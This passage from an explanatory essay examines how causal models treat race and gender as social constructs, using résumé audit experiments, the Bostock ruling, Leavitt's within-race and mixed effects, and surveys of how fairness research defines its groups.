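2. The simple model has variables for race and callbacks but none for the constituents of race. Getting a callback is not part of being Black or white, so this model can be modular too.
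3. The alignment connects the two models. It is not a causal arrow, so modularity doesn't require it to stay in place while race changes independently of the other features.
4. To change a person's race, the modeller changes the detailed features until the alignment gives a different race. Race cannot change without any change in its constituents, but neither model requires it to.

The argument that a modular model must treat race as an inherent trait assumes that race and its constituents appear in the same model. Mossé and colleagues call this the Single-Level Assumption and reject it. Their reply succeeds against the general argument because they describe a causal model in which race is a social status.

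It also limits what each model can represent. The simple model can include causes and effects of race, but none of its constituents. If schooling is part of race, a modeller can't use the simple model to ask how much of the effect of race passes through schooling, and path-specific fairness depends on questions of this kind. The detailed model can show the effect of schooling, but it has no race variable.

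### When a name and a university have different effects

An employer who reads a résumé sees only some of an applicant's features. Mossé and colleagues therefore add another alignment, which maps each person to a résumé and discards the features it leaves out. This alignment is consistent because features that the employer cannot see do not affect the callback. Many people could have the same résumé, so Mossé and colleagues assign each résumé to the most common group among the people who could have it.

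If both alignments are consistent, the résumé experiment measures an effect of race:

P(callback | do(race = white)) − P(callback | do(race = Black)) = P(callback | do(résumé with "Greg")) − P(callback | do(résumé with "Jamal"))

But a tester could also change the university. Mossé and colleagues compare replacing Greg with Jamal to replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university in Washington. Suppose a test gives these invented results:

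| Name | University | Race assigned to the résumé | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Harvard | White | 40% |
| Jamal | Harvard | Black | 28% |
| Greg | Howard | Black | 36% |

Changing the name to Jamal lowers the callback rate by 12 points, to 28%, and changing the university to Howard lowers it by 4, to 36%. Both changes count as changing the race from white to Black, so the simple model needs one callback rate for "Black". No single rate matches both results, so the alignment cannot be exactly consistent. The best compromise is 32%, which is wrong by 4 points in each case, so the alignment is approximately consistent only if the tolerance is more than 4 points. If a résumé with both changes had a callback rate of 24%, the best single rate would be 30%, with errors of up to 6 points.

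Part of the problem may come from assigning each résumé to a single race. Suppose 10% of the people who could have sent the first résumé are Black, as are 95% for the second and 60% for the third. The name then raises this share by 85 points and the university by 50. If callbacks fell in proportion to the share, a 12-point drop for the name would imply a drop of about 7 points for the university. The actual drop is 4 points, so a probabilistic alignment, which Mossé and colleagues allow, would reduce the inconsistency but not remove it.

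A company that wants to report one effect of race has to combine the two numbers somehow:

| Method | Combined effect | Resulting rate for "Black" | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 points | 32% | 4 points |
| Geometric mean | 6.9 points | 33.1% | 5.1 points |
| Maximum | 12 points | 28% | 8 points |

Mossé and colleagues mention the maximum and the geometric mean (here, the square root of 12 × 4) as alternatives to the ordinary mean. They think using the ordinary mean assumes that a theory should describe the average experience. They cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that people trying to understand sex discrimination should look at what happens to especially marginalised women, such as Black women.

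The maximum suits Crenshaw's argument, but the geometric mean does not. The geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary mean, so it gives less weight to the worst treatment. It would also be zero if changing the university made no difference, even if changing the name had a large effect.

A weighted mean depends on how common each change is. If name changes count three times as much as university changes, the combined effect is 10 points. With the weights reversed, it is 6 points. An employer who treated each résumé the same way in two cities could therefore appear to discriminate more in one of them. *Abstracting Causal Models* includes a stricter definition under which a convenient choice of probabilities cannot hide such differences. The company could avoid the problem by reporting the 12-point and 4-point effects separately, but then it would not be reporting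 a single effect of race.

### *Bostock v. Clayton County*

In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay is discrimination "because of sex", which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids. The Court had long used a counterfactual test, which it stated in a 1978 case about pension contributions. Under this test, an employer discriminates if it would have treated the person differently had the person's sex been different.

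Suppose an employer fires everyone who is attracted to people of the same sex. There are four cases to consider:

| Employee | Attracted to | Orientation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Same-sex | Fired |
| Woman | Men | Other-sex | Kept |
| Woman | Women | Same-sex | Fired |
| Man | Women | Other-sex | Kept |

In 2020 the majority compared the man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. The employer would have kept her, so the majority concluded that it discriminated because of sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman who is attracted to women. The employer would have fired her too, so they concluded that it discriminated because of orientation, not sex. Both sides could accept every row of the table, but they disagreed about which rows to compare.

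The employee's sex and the sex of the people he is attracted to together determine his orientation, so if his sex changes, at least one of the other two must change. A model with a separate variable for each of the three would violate modularity even if sex were purely biological, so this difficulty does not depend on any theory of social construction.

At the hearing, the employees' lawyer described a man and a woman who had each married a man called Bill the previous weekend. She argued that an employer who fires the man but gives the woman a few days off to celebrate is discriminating on the basis of sex. The federal government, supporting the employers, replied that the man should be compared with a woman in a same-sex relationship. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, examined these comparisons before the ruling.

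Dembroff and colleagues argue that each side chose its comparison to fit its existing beliefs about which treatment is wrong. They would replace the counterfactual test with one based on social explanation. A court would ask whether the norms and expectations attached to being a man or a woman explain the firing, and then whether the law should let employers act on them.

They are right that the counterfactual test cannot determine which of the two comparisons to use, but the choice doesn't always matter. If the employer had fired gay men and kept lesbians, it would have treated the man worse than either woman, so both comparisons would have shown discrimination.

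In terms of causal abstraction, the disagreement is about the alignment. On the dissenters' view, the simple model's gender variable has two values, man and woman, and orientation is not part of it. Mossé and colleagues describe an alternative with four values: gender-conforming man, gender-nonconforming man, gender-conforming woman and gender-nonconforming woman. Being attracted to men is then part of what makes the employee a gender-nonconforming man, so changing his orientation while keeping his sex fixed counts as changing his gender. The employer would have kept a man attracted to women, so in this model the firing is an effect of gender.

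The four-value model leads to the same decision as the Court but by different reasoning, since the majority treated sex as biological and compared the man with a woman. The model also settles whether orientation should stay fixed or vary. The dissenters hold orientation fixed when they change sex, the majority lets it change as a result of changing sex, and the four-value model allows it to change on its own.

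Mossé and colleagues suggest that consistency might be a reason to prefer the four-value model. With two values, "man" covers both an employee who was fired and one who was kept, so changing a woman to a man has no single result. The four-value model gives each value one outcome. But a variable that recorded only whether a person is attracted to the same sex would be just as consistent, and a dissenter could say that this variable, which isn't gender, is the one that matters.

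### Attributes and norms

Mossé and colleagues also distinguish discrimination by a person's attribute from discrimination by the norms that constitute the category. Suppose a company has 100 male and 100 female employees and expects women to wear skirts and men not to. It fires ten men for wearing skirts and ten women for refusing to, which is 10% of each sex. If a tester changes an employee's sex but the employee still breaks the dress code, the outcome stays the same, so the test shows no discrimination by attribute.

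All 20 people nevertheless lost their jobs because they departed from a norm about how men or women should dress. On some constructionist accounts, such norms are part of what it is to be a man or a woman. Dembroff and colleagues explain the firing of gay employees in the same way. In their view, an employer that fires a man for having a male partner is reacting to his defiance of what people expect of men, not to his sex features as such. This is close to what Julia Serano calls oppositional sexism. A column for sex would show only that the rates for men and women are equal, so an auditor would need a record of who conforms to the norm.

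The norm can also harm employees the company keeps. A woman who wears a skirt only because she fears losing her job has reason to complain, but she counts as well treated in a comparison of firing rates.

Showing that an employer enforces a norm is not enough to prove that the employer acts wrongly. During the hearing, the employers' side gave the example of a workplace that requires employees to use the shower room for their biological sex. That rule also depends on a norm, and people disagree about whether employers may enforce it. Dembroff and colleagues acknowledge that a social explanation can identify the norm, but that deciding which norms employers may act on requires a moral theory.

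### Can data choose the constituents?

Since consistency depends on how people respond to different features, a researcher might hope to discover the constituents of race from data. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extend an algorithm that builds broad categories out of detailed ones. It puts two detailed states, x₁ and x₂, in the same category if they have the same effect on the outcome:

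P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂))

Categories that meet this condition are consistent by design, but they need not be racial categories. In the résumé test, the algorithm would put Jamal, who went to Harvard and has a callback rate of 28%, in a different category from Greg, who went to Howard and has a rate of 36%. It might put Jamal in the same category as a white applicant whose rate is also 28% because of a two-year gap in employment. Nobody would call this category a race, even though it would predict callbacks perfectly.

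The algorithm's results on real data are similar. Huang and colleagues apply it to data from a job training experiment, with the change in people's income as the outcome. When they ask for two categories, one consists mostly of younger people who received the training and the other mostly of older people who did not. These categories may be useful for studying income, but they are not social groups.

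Consistency can therefore show that a category is too broad to predict how people are treated, but a theory of the group still has to specify which features belong to the category. Some theories may also fit the data badly. Huang and colleagues call the abstraction approach "empirically untested" and say it is an open question whether researchers can build race, gender or age in this way without losing the effects of the detailed features. They analyze job training, newspaper subscriptions and mortgage redlining, but do not try to build race. One of them, Alexander Tolbert, has argued elsewhere that the effects of race may vary too much for racial categories to explain much. Mossé reports in *Research Statement* that social scientists now use the framework to test for discrimination in real datasets.

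### Unusual applicants

Even with a consistent alignment, some comparisons would still not be useful. Suppose 20% of Andrews but only 4% of Annes have an engineering degree, and a tester changes "Andrew" to "Anne" on an engineer's résumé. The original résumé represents a fairly common kind of man, but the edited one represents a much rarer kind of woman, so the result may be weak evidence of how the employer treats most women.

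Mossé and colleagues reply that a comparison can matter even if one of the people compared is unusual. Someone who thinks that women with engineering degrees should have the same opportunities as men with those degrees has a good moral reason to compare them. That reason also limits what the test can show. An employer that treats the two engineers alike might still treat graduates of women's colleges worse than other graduates. To conclude that there is no discrimination, the tester must assume that no other comparison matters.

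The tester can also hold a feature fixed without denying that it is part of gender. In one of Mossé and colleagues' examples, a male actor and a female actor both wear skirts to job interviews. The skirt may be part of what constitutes gender, but the tester keeps it the same to compare a gender-nonconforming man with a gender-conforming woman. Leavitt can make similar comparisons using a different theory, in which descent determines who belongs to a race and the associated traits can therefore vary in any combination.

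For a résumé test to measure gender discrimination, then, changing the name on it must reveal something about the overall effect of gender, and the people compared must be ones whose treatment matters morally. Mossé and colleagues write that they "make no claim to have defended" the assumption that a test can meet both conditions. Likewise, they accept social constructionism only for the sake of argument, to show that it is compatible with causal models.

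### Categories that constitute one another

The detailed model must itself be modular, so its variables can't be parts of one another. This is hard to guarantee if social categories help to constitute each other. Attending Howard may be part of being Black, and Howard is a historically Black university partly because of the race of its students. Some philosophers hold that race, gender and class constitute each other in this way, and that no more basic set of features makes them up.

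Mossé and colleagues suggest that a modeller could build gender out of race in one context and race out of gender in another. Each model might work for its own test. Together, however, the models would define each category in terms of the other, and so would not explain what either ultimately consists of. Mossé and colleagues mostly set this worry aside, arguing that the constructionists they are answering do not claim that such an explanation is impossible.

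An alignment is also narrower in scope than a constitutive diagram is meant to be. It specifies only which features make an individual a member, given what the category means now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to know how that meaning would change if society changed. For example, if choosing mathematics stopped being part of being a man, the alignment itself would change, but no intervention in either model can change it. A modeller could try adding the share of mathematics applicants who are men to the detailed model and making the alignment depend on it, so that choosing mathematics would count towards being a man only while the share was high.

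Even this would leave out how such patterns persist. If few women apply to study mathematics, teachers may expect girls to be less interested in it, and fewer girls may then apply. Standard causal diagrams do not allow a variable to affect itself through a loop. A common way to avoid the loop is to give each year its own variables, so that this year's applications affect next year's expectations, which affect applications the year after. Causal diagrams also usually represent causes as features of individuals, while subordination, which is central to Haslanger's definitions, is a relation between people. Mossé describes a follow-up paper, *Causal Models for Social Constructions*, that addresses both the loops and the relations.

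## Which other traits should be held fixed when the group is varied?

Anyone who compares a person from one group with a person from another has to decide how else the two may differ. Most tests for discrimination allow no other difference. When Claire Adida and colleagues tested French employers for bias against Muslims, they invented applicants of Senegalese origin and varied only the religion that the résumé suggested. Employers responded less favourably to the Muslim applicant.

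Leavitt points out that the French debate is mainly about a different comparison, between Muslims of North African origin, who often speak Arabic, and Christians of European origin. The study included neither group. Because it held origin fixed, the two people it compared were both unusual members of the categories the public argues about.

Researchers usually defend holding all else equal as a requirement of sound causal inference. Leavitt thinks both sides of the dispute about race and causation have accepted this requirement too readily. Sen and Wasow accept it and study one element of race at a time, while Kohler-Hausmann concludes from it that discrimination cannot be a causal effect of race. Leavitt argues that causal inference does not require holding all else equal, and that choosing what to hold fixed amounts to a claim about what the category is.

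### Four answers from the same prosecutors

Suppose prosecutors read arrest files and decide whether to bring charges. Each file gives the person's race, b or w, and the neighbourhood where police made the arrest. Prosecutors charge 20% of people arrested in Hillside and 60% of those arrested in Riverside, whatever their race. Riverside accounts for 70% of arrests of group b, but only 20% of arrests of group w.

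Let y(b, v) be the share of prosecutors who would bring charges if the file showed race b and other traits v. The all-else-equal effect compares files that differ only in race, and averages the differences using one set of weights, p(v), for both groups:

all-else-equal effect = Σ [y(b, v) − y(w, v)] × p(v)

The sum runs over all the possible traits v. In this example the effect is zero, because race makes no difference in either neighbourhood.

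The within-race effect gives each group its own weights. If these match where police arrest each group, the formula is

within-race effect = Σ y(b, v) × p(v | b) − Σ y(w, v) × p(v | w)

For group b, this gives 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%. For group w, it gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. The within-race effect is therefore 20 percentage points.

Mixed effects hold some traits fixed and let others vary with race. If f stands for the fixed traits and u for the free ones, the formula is

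mixed effect = Σ p(f) × [Σ y(b, f, u) × p(u | b, f) − Σ y(w, f, u) × p(u | w, f)]

The inner sums run over u and the outer sum over f. To see the difference this makes, suppose the rates of 20% and 60% apply to people without a previous conviction, and a conviction raises each rate by 20 points. In both neighbourhoods, 50% of group b and 30% of group w have a conviction.

| What the researcher holds fixed | What varies with race | Effect |
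|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood and conviction | Nothing | 0 points |
| Neighbourhood | Conviction | 4 points |
| Conviction | Neighbourhood | 20 points |
| Nothing | Neighbourhood and conviction | 24 points |

Each of these is an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Someone who reports "the effect of race on charging" without saying which traits were held fixed could mean any of the four.

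### Is the 20-point gap an effect of race?

The within-race effect can differ from the gap between two groups' charging rates. In the version without convictions, half of the prosecutors might charge 10 points more often than average and the other half 10 points less often. If the strict half read three quarters of group b's files and one quarter of group w's, the recorded charging rates would be 53% for group b and 23% for group w, a gap of 30 points. The within-race effect would still be 20 points, because it averages how every prosecutor would respond to both groups' files. Leavitt calls it causal for this reason.

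Race is less clearly the cause. No prosecutor in the example responds to the race on the file. The neighbourhood changes the charging rate by 40 points, and the share of arrests made in Riverside differs by 50 points between the groups, so their charging rates differ by 20 points (40 × 0.5). A thick constructionist who counts neighbourhood as part of race can call this gap an effect of race. A thin constructionist, or someone who thinks race is ancestry, would call it an effect of neighbourhood that falls more heavily on group b. All three could accept the calculation and agree that the prosecutors' practice is unfair.

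Mossé and colleagues describe a simple rule, which is to vary the traits that constitute race and control for those that are distinct from it. Leavitt agrees that a thick account of race favours the within-race effect, but he thinks a researcher can have other reasons to hold a trait fixed. For example, political scientists Daniel Butler and David Broockman sent state legislators requests for help under racially distinctive names, and stated the sender's party in some of them so that legislators would not have to infer it from race. A researcher who does this can learn whether race matters apart from party without believing that party is distinct from race.

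One experiment can estimate all four effects in the table. The experimenter gives prosecutors files at random, averages the responses to each combination of race and traits, and applies the chosen weights. Every prosecutor must have the same chance of receiving any particular file, or differences between prosecutors could distort the result. Race can be correlated with neighbourhood, as long as every combination the weights require appears in the experiment. For example, the experimenter could mark 75% of Riverside files and 25% of Hillside files as group b.

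Researchers often use whatever weights their experimental design implies. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles made up of several randomly assigned traits. The review found that 88% of the articles gave every value of every trait an equal chance of appearing, and that fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the chances they used. If an experimenter uses equal chances for the arrest files and simply compares the average responses by race, half of each group's files come from Riverside, and the result is the all-else-equal effect.

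### Josh Martin and Josué Martínez

Leavitt applies his distinction to an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta (2024), in *Se Habla Español*, had a national sample of Hispanic adults listen to a campaign speech by an invented state representative. An introduction named him as either Josh Martin, who is white, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version, and the same recordings were used for both candidates. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, willingness to vote for him and feeling represented.

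Zárate and colleagues compared the two candidates within each version of the speech. Listeners preferred Martínez when the speech was in English but showed no detectable preference in either Spanish version.

For his reanalysis, Leavitt uses only the two Spanish versions:

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Martínez | 0.49 | 0.62 |

He takes his weights from real candidates for the US House of Representatives who ran advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Among them, 96% of the 49 Anglo (non-Hispanic white) candidates spoke with an American accent, and 83% of the 77 Hispanic candidates spoke with a native accent.

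The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03) when both candidates have the same mix of accents. The within-race effect, which uses each group's own mix, is 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward a Hispanic candidate who speaks Spanish the way Hispanic candidates typically do.

The ratings can also be described more simply as rewarding a native accent, since listeners rated Martin just as highly as Martínez when he had one. *A Comment on "Se Habla Español"*, by Cruz Cortés, Lee and colleagues, likewise summarises the original finding as higher Hispanic support for both candidates when they speak native-like Spanish than when they speak only English. Calling the 0.10 a preference for Hispanic candidates therefore assumes that a native accent is part of being Hispanic. Leavitt reports that much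 of the research on Latino politics takes this view. But economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, discussing an earlier study of employers, treated accent as something to hold fixed in order to isolate discrimination against Hispanic people as such.

Leavitt treats the weights as part of the question, so the confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty about them. Only two of the 49 Anglo candidates spoke with a native accent. If 30% had, the same ratings would give a within-race effect of about 0.07. A researcher who thinks the next generation of Anglo candidates will speak better Spanish might prefer that figure.

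### When the name decides what else changes

A researcher can choose these weights only when the file or recording supplies the traits. If a file contains just a name, such as DeShawn or Connor, the prosecutor has to guess the person's race and may also guess their neighbourhood and past record. Changing the name can then change the prosecutor's beliefs about these other traits too, and the researcher doesn't control which ones.

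Some prosecutors may not register the racial difference between the names at all. Leavitt therefore defines the effect only for those whose perception of race changes from white to Black when the name does. No one can identify these people individually, because each reads only one version of a file. But their average response can be estimated as

effect of perceived race = effect of the name on decisions ÷ effect of the name on the share who perceive the person as Black

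In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the names changed the callback rate by 3.2 percentage points. If the names changed perceived race for 80% of employers, the effect on those employers would be 3.2 ÷ 0.8 = 4 points. Most such studies do not measure what race the decision makers perceived, so they can report only the smaller figure.

The formula assumes that nobody reads the names in reverse, taking DeShawn to be white and Connor to be Black. It also assumes that the name affects the decision only through what people believe about the person, and that changing the name does not change the other beliefs of anyone who would perceive the same race under either name. The last assumption would fail if an employer took both Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh to be white but thought that Lakisha was poorer.

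Many researchers also look for names that change perceived race and nothing else. Leavitt shows that the formula does not require such names. If a name also changes beliefs about class, the result is still an effect of perceived race, but a mixed or within-race one. He adds that this may be the effect of interest if, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, perceiving someone's race involves perceiving other traits.

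Zárate and colleagues asked listeners what race they thought the candidate was. When the speech was in English, the name and racial label changed the answer for about 86% of listeners. Among them, perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20. In both Spanish versions, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The accent also changed who listeners thought was Hispanic. When Martin spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% thought he was Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. When Martínez spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35% thought he was white, compared with 6% when he spoke English.

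The 0.14 is probably not an all-else-equal effect. In a separate survey by Elizabeth Elder and Matthew Hayes, people rated the name Josué as much more foreign than white-sounding names, and as somewhat more working-class and less Republican. Listeners may have inferred these traits from the candidate's race, which would make them consequences of perceiving it, or the name may have suggested them directly. Leavitt accepts that no data could distinguish the two, because they differ only in the order of the listener's thoughts. A tester who relies on a name can therefore obtain a valid causal effect without knowing exactly which traits that effect includes.

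### Parity with some traits fixed

Leavitt writes about human decision makers, but his formulas also apply to a company's hiring system. Let y(a, v) be the system's recommendation rate for members of group a with features v, where v includes everything the system uses except the group column. If the system ignores that column, the all-else-equal effect is always zero. If the weights match the real applicants, the within-race effect is the difference between the groups' recommendation rates, which demographic parity requires to be zero. So a company choosing between fairness through unawareness and demographic parity is also choosing whether to hold all other traits fixed or none of them.

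Conditional parity falls between the two. It requires equal recommendation rates among people who have the same values of certain approved features, F:

P(Ŷ = 1 | F = f, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | F = f, A = b), for every f

Conditional parity holds the approved features fixed and lets all other traits vary. In the charging example, prosecutors violate parity by 20 points when only previous convictions are fixed, but they satisfy it when neighbourhood is fixed too. Almost any system that does not use the group column can be made to pass by approving more features. However, conditional parity is stricter than requiring a mixed effect of zero, because a mixed effect is an average. If a system favours one group among people with a conviction and the other group among people without one, these differences could cancel out to give a mixed effect of zero, but the system would still violate conditional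 parity.

Path-specific fairness, which removes only effects that follow unfair causal routes, also separates what may differ between groups from what may not. But it depends on causal relationships, while Leavitt's weights depend on any association. If group b is younger on average and prosecutors charge young people more often, letting age vary with race adds to the within-race effect but not to a path-specific effect.

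This makes Leavitt's approach easier to apply when people disagree about the causal diagram. A researcher only has to decide whether to hold postcode fixed, not whether it is a cause of race, an effect of race or part of race. However, a trait that is not held fixed may contribute to the gap for reasons unrelated to how society treats the group.

### A rule from health care

Health researchers have a published rule for deciding which differences count. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to access-related factors, clinical needs, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. According to Leavitt, Thomas McGuire and colleagues turned this definition into a calculation of a mixed effect, in which both groups are given the same distribution of health but each keeps its own distribution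 of traits such as income and education.

For example, suppose that doctors refer 70% of better-off patients and 50% of poor patients with the same condition to a specialist, whatever their race. Half of the Black patients and a fifth of the white patients are poor, so doctors refer 60% of Black patients and 66% of white patients. McGuire and colleagues' method counts this 6-point difference as a disparity, although doctors refer Black and white patients with the same income at the same rate, because being poor is not a medical reason to miss a referral.

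Small changes in the wording of a definition can change which differences count as disparities. *Disparities in the Clinical Encounter*, a study of children with special health care needs in Virginia, describes the Institute's definition of a disparity as the difference that remains after accounting for "other potentially mediating factors". Income could be one of those factors, and holding it fixed would reduce the 6-point difference to zero. In Leavitt's summary, only needs and preferences can justify a difference, but the definition he quotes also excludes differences caused by access-related factors. If health insurance is one of these factors, a gap caused by insurance is a disparity under his summary but not under the definition.

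Even a precise rule leaves some hard cases. If Black patients decline an operation more often because hospitals have treated their families badly, holding preferences fixed removes an effect of that mistreatment from the measured disparity. Still, anyone can see what the rule excludes and object to it. The rule also sorts traits by whether they are good reasons for different treatment, which doesn't require a theory of race, so a thick constructionist and someone who thinks race is ancestry could both adopt it.

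### Groups that barely overlap

Holding traits fixed becomes harder as groups lead more separate lives. In Leavitt's example, 60% of Black arrestees come from a disadvantaged neighbourhood and have a long record, 20% have only the neighbourhood, 15% have only the record and 5% have neither. Among white arrestees, 5% have both traits and 60% have neither, while the other two figures are the same. If a researcher compares only people with exactly one of the traits, the combinations that are fairly common in both groups, the comparison covers 35% of each group. To represent most Black arrestees, the common weights have to include people with both traits, who make up only 5% of white arrestees.

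The philosopher Alexander Tolbert thinks such problems are a reason to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause. Estimating an effect from records normally requires what statisticians call positivity. For every combination of background traits x that the researcher holds fixed, there must be some chance of finding members of each group:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

No enslaved person in the United States held a position of privilege, so no records could show how one would have fared in such a position. Tolbert thinks this creates a dilemma for Haslanger, who defines races by hierarchy. The more thoroughly a society subordinates a group, the less the group overlaps with others, and the less anyone can learn about the effects of belonging to it. He adds that reducing inequality might therefore be necessary for learning about these effects, as well as for justice.

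The problem affects some estimands more than others. An experimenter who invents files can combine any race with any neighbourhood, however rare the combination is in reality. A researcher who lets neighbourhood vary with race does not need the groups to overlap in neighbourhood. Tolbert considers a similar objection, that wealth and neighbourhood are consequences of race and so do not belong among the background traits. He replies that, on Haslanger's view, they also help to create and maintain races. That may be true of a society's racial categories, but a study of individuals would have to adjust for causes of each person's race, and it doesn't follow that a person's wealth is one of them.

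### Unequal effects under one label

Tolbert also questions categories that combine very different people. He compares race to total cholesterol, which is the sum of one type that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it. The effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type increases. Similarly, "Black" in American data covers both descendants of people enslaved in the United States and recent Nigerian immigrants, whom immigration rules may select for their education.

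The charging example shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose that 80% of group b are descendants of enslaved people and 20% are recent immigrants. Riverside accounts for 80% of the descendants' arrests and 30% of the immigrants' arrests, which gives the original 70% for the group as a whole. Compared with group w, the within-race effect is 24 points for the descendants and 4 points for the immigrants, which averages to 20. If immigrants became half of the group, the effect would fall to 14 points even if prosecutors behaved exactly as before.

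Tolbert argues in *Restricted Racial Realism* that this kind of instability makes race an unreliable variable for general conclusions in social science, and that race is real only within limited settings where its relations to other things are stable. But a company that audits its own hiring only needs a conclusion about its own applicants, and a within-race effect that uses their actual traits can provide it. Tolbert's argument does rule out treating the company's result as the effect of race in general, or assuming that it applies equally to everyone with the same label.

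### Does descent bring an inherent trait back?

Leavitt's formulas allow a researcher to combine either race with any set of other traits. He justifies this by saying that descent, "actual or presumed", determines who belongs to a race. On this view, a white man arrested in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood is an unusual member of his group, but still a member. In Leavitt's version of Sen and Wasow's image, the other traits are sticks, and membership is the string that ties them into a bundle.

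If descent means actual ancestry, membership consists in having an inherent trait. Leavitt can still say that the category "Black" has social content, but thin constructionists use the same test for whether a particular person is Black. Presumed descent depends instead on what other people believe about a person's ancestry. A society could presume that someone has African ancestors when she has none.

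Leavitt says that nearly all theories of race base membership on descent, citing Haslanger and Paul Taylor among others. Both mention ancestry, but they also make social position part of membership. They could reasonably object that descent is necessary but not sufficient.

This objection matters more for some of the effects than for others. In the abstraction model where race consists of ancestry, appearance, name and schooling, race can't change while all four stay the same, so the all-else-equal effect is undefined. A mixed effect is defined only if people of both races can have each combination of the fixed features, but the within-race effect requires only the combinations that members of each group actually have. Someone who rejects Leavitt's premise about descent can therefore still use the within-race effect, which best suits a thick account of race.

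For the other effects, the premise is stronger than the formulas require. The formulas require only a criterion of membership separate from the traits on the researcher's list, and it need not be descent or any other inherent trait. Leavitt himself extends the approach to religion. A woman of European origin who converts to Islam becomes a Muslim without changing her ancestry or first language, so a researcher can hold those traits fixed or let them vary.

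## What should a fairness report say about its groups?

The gap that a fairness test finds can depend on who assigned the group labels, how broad the categories are and which other traits the researcher held fixed. Readers need to know these choices to judge the result, but fairness papers often leave them out.

### What papers say about race

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined papers from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading academic conference on algorithmic fairness. They chose papers that mentioned race and had abstracts about fairness, bias or discrimination. After excluding five extended abstracts, which have little room for explanations, they had 60 papers. Abdu read each one line by line and recorded its racial categories, how it described the differences between racial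 groups, and any reasons it gave for its choices.

Of the 60 papers, 24 used no racial categories, and 12 used abstract categories that could stand for almost any group. The other 24 used 14 different sets of specific categories. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white or something close to it. No paper used exactly the US census categories.

Only 9 of these 24 papers gave any reason for their categories, and only 3 said how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one left them out. The paper with the "mixed" category reported results for three sets of categories. "Asian" and "Hispanic" appeared in the first set but not the second, and the paper didn't say whether these people were then counted as "other".

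Some reasons concerned the setting, such as the history of race in the United States. Others were practical: the data came with those categories, or the algorithm could handle only two groups. One team had no data on protected attributes and used the first two-valued feature in its dataset instead. This is enough to check that an algorithm runs, but not how it treats any protected group.

Abdu and colleagues also found that 27 papers described racial groups in terms of legal protection and 25 in terms of social advantage or disadvantage, but only 6 in terms of observable differences and only 2 in terms of ancestral origin. Few of these papers therefore say that race is an inherent trait, so critics who think fairness research treats it as one have to argue from what the methods imply.

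One person did all the coding, and some researchers may have explained their categories in supplements that she did not count. Abdu and colleagues also note that the FAccT community has since become more self-critical, so the figures may not apply to current FAccT papers.

### Newer counts

*Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers published between 2021 and 2025. Many reduced Blackness to skin tone or dialect, and only two described it as anything other than a set of categorical features. One of the two included the political identity of people who act in solidarity with a global Black community. Expecting papers to go beyond categorical features is a stricter standard than Abdu and colleagues used, because a paper that tests how a model responds to dialect could explain that choice well and still not meet it.

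Papers about gender seem to state their limits more often. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews 189 papers on bias in AI, of which 151 studied gender. Of these, 138 used only two genders, and 114 of those mentioned this as a limitation. An earlier survey of 176 articles, which *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) cites, found that only 7% defined gender to include transgender or nonbinary people, and more than half of those did not apply the definition in their analysis.

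A good definition can be short. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) studies which gender language models attribute to an imaginary writer. It defines "gender" as the social category a model infers from stereotyped cues in the writing, and it makes no claims about biological sex. This is enough for readers because the study concerns only what the models infer.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) also explains its categories, saying that they represent politically and socially important groups in the United States, but this explanation fits its procedure less well. An AI model labels each generated face by apparent race. Two members of the research team checked some of the labels and sometimes disagreed with each other. Apparent race may be the right thing to measure in pictures of people who don't exist,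 but a group's political importance does not explain why a face should show who belongs to it.

### Ten questions about a counterfactual

Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten assumptions that people should state before asking what would have happened if someone's race or gender had been different. Their example is again Nora, the rejected Latina applicant.

Four of the assumptions concern the category itself. Modellers should say what they think race is, why they chose that theory, whom they consulted about it, and how race works in the society they are studying.

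Four more requests concern how to compare the real Nora with the imagined one. One approach, from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, is to take the possible situations in which Nora is not Latina and pick those most similar to the actual one. The other is to use a causal model. If only her race differs in the most similar situation, her test scores stay the same, whereas a causal model also changes any scores that race affects. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask modellers to justify their approach, check whether the other would give a different answer, say what they mean by "similar", and explain why their criteria make sense socially.

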